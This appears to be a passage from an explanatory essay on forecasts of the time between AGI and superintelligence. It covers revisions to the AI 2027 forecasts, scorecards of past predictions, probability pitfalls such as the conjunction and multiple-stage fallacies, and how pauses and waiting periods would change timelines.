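In December 2025 both forecasts became longer. The new model gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff as short as the old model's median. Lifland then shortened the takeoff a little because the model left out AI's help with designing and making chips, raising the chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%. By February 2026, Lifland's median takeoff was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about one year.

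In April the medians for AC and TED-AI both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between them hardly changed. In August the AC forecast moved earlier again, but the group also began to simulate the training runs that turn better algorithms into a better model. This made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Ord's argument about generation time, published the same month, also supports a slower takeoff.

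The November forecast is harder to separate. If SAR arrived in mid-2027, TED-AI would have to follow within about six months to arrive before 2028. But in the December 2025 model, simulations with early automation also tend to have fast takeoffs. Among those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened more sharply than in AI 2027's model, about twice the share among all simulations. If the current version keeps that link, selecting simulations that match METR's finding also favors short intervals between SAR and TED-AI, even though METR measured nothing beyond SAR.

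Kokotajlo questioned this link in December 2025. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if AGI came late, because companies would have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then. Davidson also treated the date of automation and what follows it as separate questions, and METR's report changed his view of the first more than the second.

The group has also used its model to estimate how much policy could lengthen the interval. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) considers a rule requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research. If the rule started in January 2027, it would delay SAR by a median of about 2 months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, lengthening the time between them by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. A single six-week delay to one large training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3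 days, because research would continue in the meantime.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's dated predictions for 2025. They estimated that AI progress that year, where it could be measured, had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
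| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in coding task length | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last grade depends on which prediction the authors use. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, and task length grew at only 66% of the pace that graph predicted. The overall score also depends on how they average the results. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors prefer to average by category.

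By August they put the pace at 70–90%. Some predictions about society and politics did worse. China had not merged its AI projects, as the scenario had predicted it would, and public concern about AI had not grown, at least in the survey they had chosen. In November they estimated that AI's acceleration of research, which had been one of the measures furthest behind in August, was five months ahead of the scenario.

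The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a world moving at 70–90% of its pace may still be ahead of those medians. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

The 65% figure was also used to extend the rest of the scenario's timeline. The takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. This assumes that a pace measured while people did most of the research still applies once AI does it, whereas the scenario's central claim is that the pace changes completely at that point.

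### Todd's scores for everyone else

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of progress. He included his own forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
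| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
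| AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect anything the leaders promised in 6 months to take 6 to 18 months.

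Eric Schmidt was one of the few who foresaw the breakthrough in mathematics, in July 2025. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd attributes his errors to assuming that the faster trend since 2024 would partly revert to the older one, and to misreading percentage scores. When a benchmark score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who see a score rise from 2% to 4% and expect another 2 points will be far too cautious.

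These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on measurable tasks, but they give less guidance about work that no test can check, such as deciding which research to pursue. Nardo (2026) adds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Decisions by governments and companies could affect the time from AGI to superintelligence as much as any property of the algorithms.

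### No record yet tests the interval

Nobody can yet score forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence, because neither milestone has arrived. All scores so far cover progress before AI takes over AI research. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark result of 2026 correctly and still be wrong by decades about what happens after SAR.

The time from AC to SAR will be the first direct test of part of the takeoff forecasts. A gap of a few months would support the short forecasts for that stage, and a gap of several years would count heavily against them. Even a very short gap would not test the forecasts for the later steps to TED-AI and superintelligence.

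## Getting from a story to a probability

Until events test the forecasts, readers have to judge how likely a story such as AI 2027 is. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

### Linda and the professional forecasters

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students chose the feminist bank teller.

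This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge how well each answer fits Linda instead of how many ways it could be true. When they left out her description and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. Training and money help only partly. In one version of the test, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake. So did 56% of people choosing which answer to bet on for $10.

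Forecasters can make the same mistake when one event seems to cause another. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together, over three times as high.

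An invasion would be a good reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people think about how likely the break would be after an invasion, and that this high probability raises their estimate of both events happening. A story about self-improving AI can have the same effect. "A million AI researchers redesign the algorithms, and superintelligence arrives within a year" may sound more likely than "superintelligence arrives within a year", even though the second statement covers every way it could happen.

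Stories also tend to be about plans that work. A plan can fail in many ways, each too unlikely to get a story of its own. Suppose a chip shortage, a power shortage, a war, a new law and a serious accident each have a 15% chance of delaying superintelligence. If they are independent, the chance of at least one delay is 56%.

### Five steps at 80% each

Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake much less often when a question is about numbers of cases instead of probabilities, so it helps to imagine 1,000 possible futures in which a company has just built a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Suppose that superintelligence follows within a year only if five things happen, and that each has an 80% chance.

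| What has to happen | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms keep bringing the next improvement sooner | 800 |
| A shortage of chips does not hold up experiments for long | 640 |
| The company can train and test each new system in weeks | 512 |
| Skill at AI research carries over to nearly everything else | 410 |
| Nobody deliberately slows the work | 328 |

If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. At 90% per step the chance would be 59%, and at 70% it would be 17%.

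AI 2027 contains far more than five details, so the chance that all of them come true is close to zero, as its authors knew. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is still valuable to work through a specific possibility in detail, even an unlikely one.

The scenario's low overall probability doesn't make a short interval unlikely, because the interval depends on only some of the scenario's steps. For example, superintelligence could follow SAR within a year even if OpenBrain's rivals were two years behind instead of three to nine months.

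### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make an outcome look far too unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of getting through each, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. By the time Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than they first seemed.

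Another problem is that people avoid probabilities near 100%. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, gives the example of a claim whose true probability is 90%. Someone splits it into 24 steps, assigns each a cautious-sounding 95%, and multiplies them to get 29%. If the steps were independent, each would need a probability of 99.6% to give 90% overall. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps.

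The five steps from SAR to superintelligence may also have a common cause. Suppose AI research is easy for machines to speed up in 75% of possible futures, and each step then has a 95% chance of happening. In the other 25%, each step has a 35% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but all five happen in 58% of futures instead of 33%. The correct figures to multiply would be 80%, 88%, 92%, 94% and 95%, because each success is evidence that AI research is easy to speed up.

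The first three steps could plausibly be linked in this way. If a better researcher learns much more from each experiment, progress is more likely to keep accelerating, chips matter less and tests can be shorter. The last step may be linked in the opposite direction, because very fast progress could make governments more likely to intervene.

Other routes may also lead to the same outcome. For example, even if skill at AI research doesn't carry over to other fields, a company could still build a broad superintelligence by gathering data from every field very quickly. If other routes succeed in a quarter of the remaining 42% of futures, the total probability rises from 58% to 69%.

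*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same discovery, the true chance could be as low as 10%. People who expect a short interval can overstate its probability this way, and sceptics can understate it by listing more steps.

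Some people object to calling it a fallacy to multiply the probabilities of successive steps. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did take the earlier steps into account, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He wanted evidence that the method performs badly. Another commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting project, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied steps all the time.

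The multiplication is correct, so the result is only as accurate as the probabilities used. Forecasters can check it by also estimating the chance of the final outcome directly. If multiplying gives 33% and the direct estimate is 70%, they should be able to say which step is more likely than it looked or which route to the outcome they left out.

### The likeliest interval, the median and the mean

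A story also has to give a single length for the interval between AGI and superintelligence, and the most likely length can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster considers only three possible lengths.

| Interval | Chance | Chance of this interval or a shorter one | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 40% | 0.4 years |
| 4 years | 30% | 70% | 1.2 years |
| 20 years | 30% | 100% | 6.0 years |

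The most likely interval, or mode, is 1 year, so a writer who wants to tell the most likely story will choose it. But the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the interval will be at least 4 years. The median is 4 years, because the running total of the probabilities passes 50% there. The mean is 0.4 + 1.2 + 6.0 = 7.6 years.

The mean, median and mode can change by different amounts when a forecast is revised. If the longest interval were 50 years instead of 20, the mean would rise to 16.6 years while the mode and median stayed the same. If the chance of a 1-year interval rose from 40% to 51%, with the extra 11 points taken from the 4-year interval, the median would drop from 4 years to 1. For someone who needs two years after AGI to set up an inspection agency, the useful figure is the chance that the interval is shorter than that, which is 40% in the original forecast.

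In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was their modal year for AGI, not their median. According to Lifland's interview, 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they finished, his median had moved later, but nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

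The group explains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that when it released its new model, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and other newspapers compared the old modal year with the new median forecasts. This made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to late 2029, a change of one to two years, but counting from the old modal year of 2027 makes it two to three. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

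### What scenario planning is for

Tversky and Kahneman warn against using stories as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they say a story can show that an outcome is possible or make people think of something they had overlooked. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out a whole scenario made them notice connections they had missed. It also gave them predictions specific enough to grade later.

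Planners usually write several scenarios and look for decisions that would work in most of them. The European think tank CFG built such a set between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine, including whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster. It treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations (2⁹). It discarded many of these and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

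CFG dropped some combinations because they contradicted themselves and others because they were less useful to policymakers. For example, it left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because it says the futures with misuse matter more for policy. The share of scenarios in which something happens therefore doesn't indicate how probable it is. CFG also considered a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but did not make it one of the nine factors.

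Planners rarely give each story its own probability. If each of ten detailed stories has a chance of well under 1%, the numbers give little information about the futures between them. Forcing the ten to add up to 100% would suggest that nothing else could happen. People who see probabilities are also tempted to prepare only for the most likely story. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback for slower progress.

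Planners need some idea of the odds to decide where to spend money, but a rough estimate is often enough. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage should superintelligence arrive less than a year after AGI, it is worth buying whenever the chance of so short an interval is above 10%. Two experts who put that chance at 20% and 70% can therefore agree to buy it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. They suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, about halfway to the second threshold.

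### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect the outcome by changing what companies and governments do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on people's choices, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. The time from AGI to superintelligence also depends on people's choices.

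Most forecasts of a short interval assume that people will not choose to slow down. Lifland and colleagues say that their August 2026 forecasts apply if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". To turn such a forecast into an overall probability, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and a one-year interval has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one, the overall chance of a one-year interval is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%.

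Warnings of a short interval may make a slowdown more likely. US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They cited the risk that progress could soon accelerate beyond human control.

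In November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which sounds much less substantial, though Lifland considers that estimate slightly too low.

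Both judgements can be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

A wait that applies to every new model lengthens the interval more. Anthropic has also agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Lifland estimates that the same wait would delay SAR by about two weeks, so the time from SAR to superintelligence would grow by roughly three weeks. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

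Predictions of a short interval between AGI and superintelligence can also lead people to speed up AI development instead of preventing the predicted outcome. Investors may pay for more chips, and governments may race. A critique of Aschenbrenner in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that some desperate measures to win a race by 2027 would become unnecessary if superintelligence were further away.

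These reactions make forecasts harder to score. If superintelligence takes three years instead of one, a forecaster might say that the 14-day waits broke the condition of maximum speed. To avoid such arguments, forecasters should say beforehand how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

### Five questions to ask about a timetable

A reader can turn a story into a rough probability with five questions:

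1. What exactly are the two milestones?
2. Which step makes progress go faster?
3. How does the interval change if that step is weaker?
4. Who gains if people believe the story?
5. What would count against it?

Schmidt's April 2025 timetable is a good test because it gives dates for both milestones. It puts human-level AI one to three years before AI smarter than all humans put together, which is a much higher end point than most other forecasts use.

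In Schmidt's later version, a million AI researchers make progress faster. His forecast depends on how much they would speed up research and whether the resulting AI would be good at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence.

Schmidt gives no figure for the speed-up, so the table uses four possible values. Patel's forecast puts about six years of ordinary progress between the best AI researchers and superintelligence. Schmidt's end point is higher than Patel's, so the table also includes a gap of 20 years, chosen only for illustration.

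| Speed of progress after AGI | Interval if the distance is 6 years | Interval if the distance is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (the top of Naam's range) | 4.8 years | 16 years |
| 2 times (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times (the top of Davidson's range without an explosion) | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 times (Aschenbrenner's assumption) | 7 months | 2 years |

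Three of the four speeds give an interval of three years or less at the shorter distance, but only the tenfold speed does at the longer one. Suppose a reader considers the four speeds equally likely and gives the longer distance a 75% chance. The chance of an interval of three years or less is then 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 25% = 37.5%. Adding a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown that rules out such a short interval lowers this to 30%.

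Other readers will choose different weights, which can change the result considerably. Someone who rules out the tenfold speed-up and considers the other three equally likely gets 13%, less than half the earlier estimate. The most useful evidence would therefore show how much faster automated researchers could work with a limited supply of chips. All these figures assume that AGI has arrived, so the chance that Schmidt's dates are also right must be lower.

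Schmidt's investments would gain if people believed the timetable, so support from people who would not profit from it should count for more.

The clearest evidence against the timetable would be three years passing after human-level AI without anything close to superintelligence, but evidence for or against it could come sooner. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company and its models still improved only twice as fast as before, the interval would be three years at the shorter distance and ten at the longer one. If the models instead improved ten times as fast for several months, including at work outside AI research, a reader who had started at 13% should move well above 30%.
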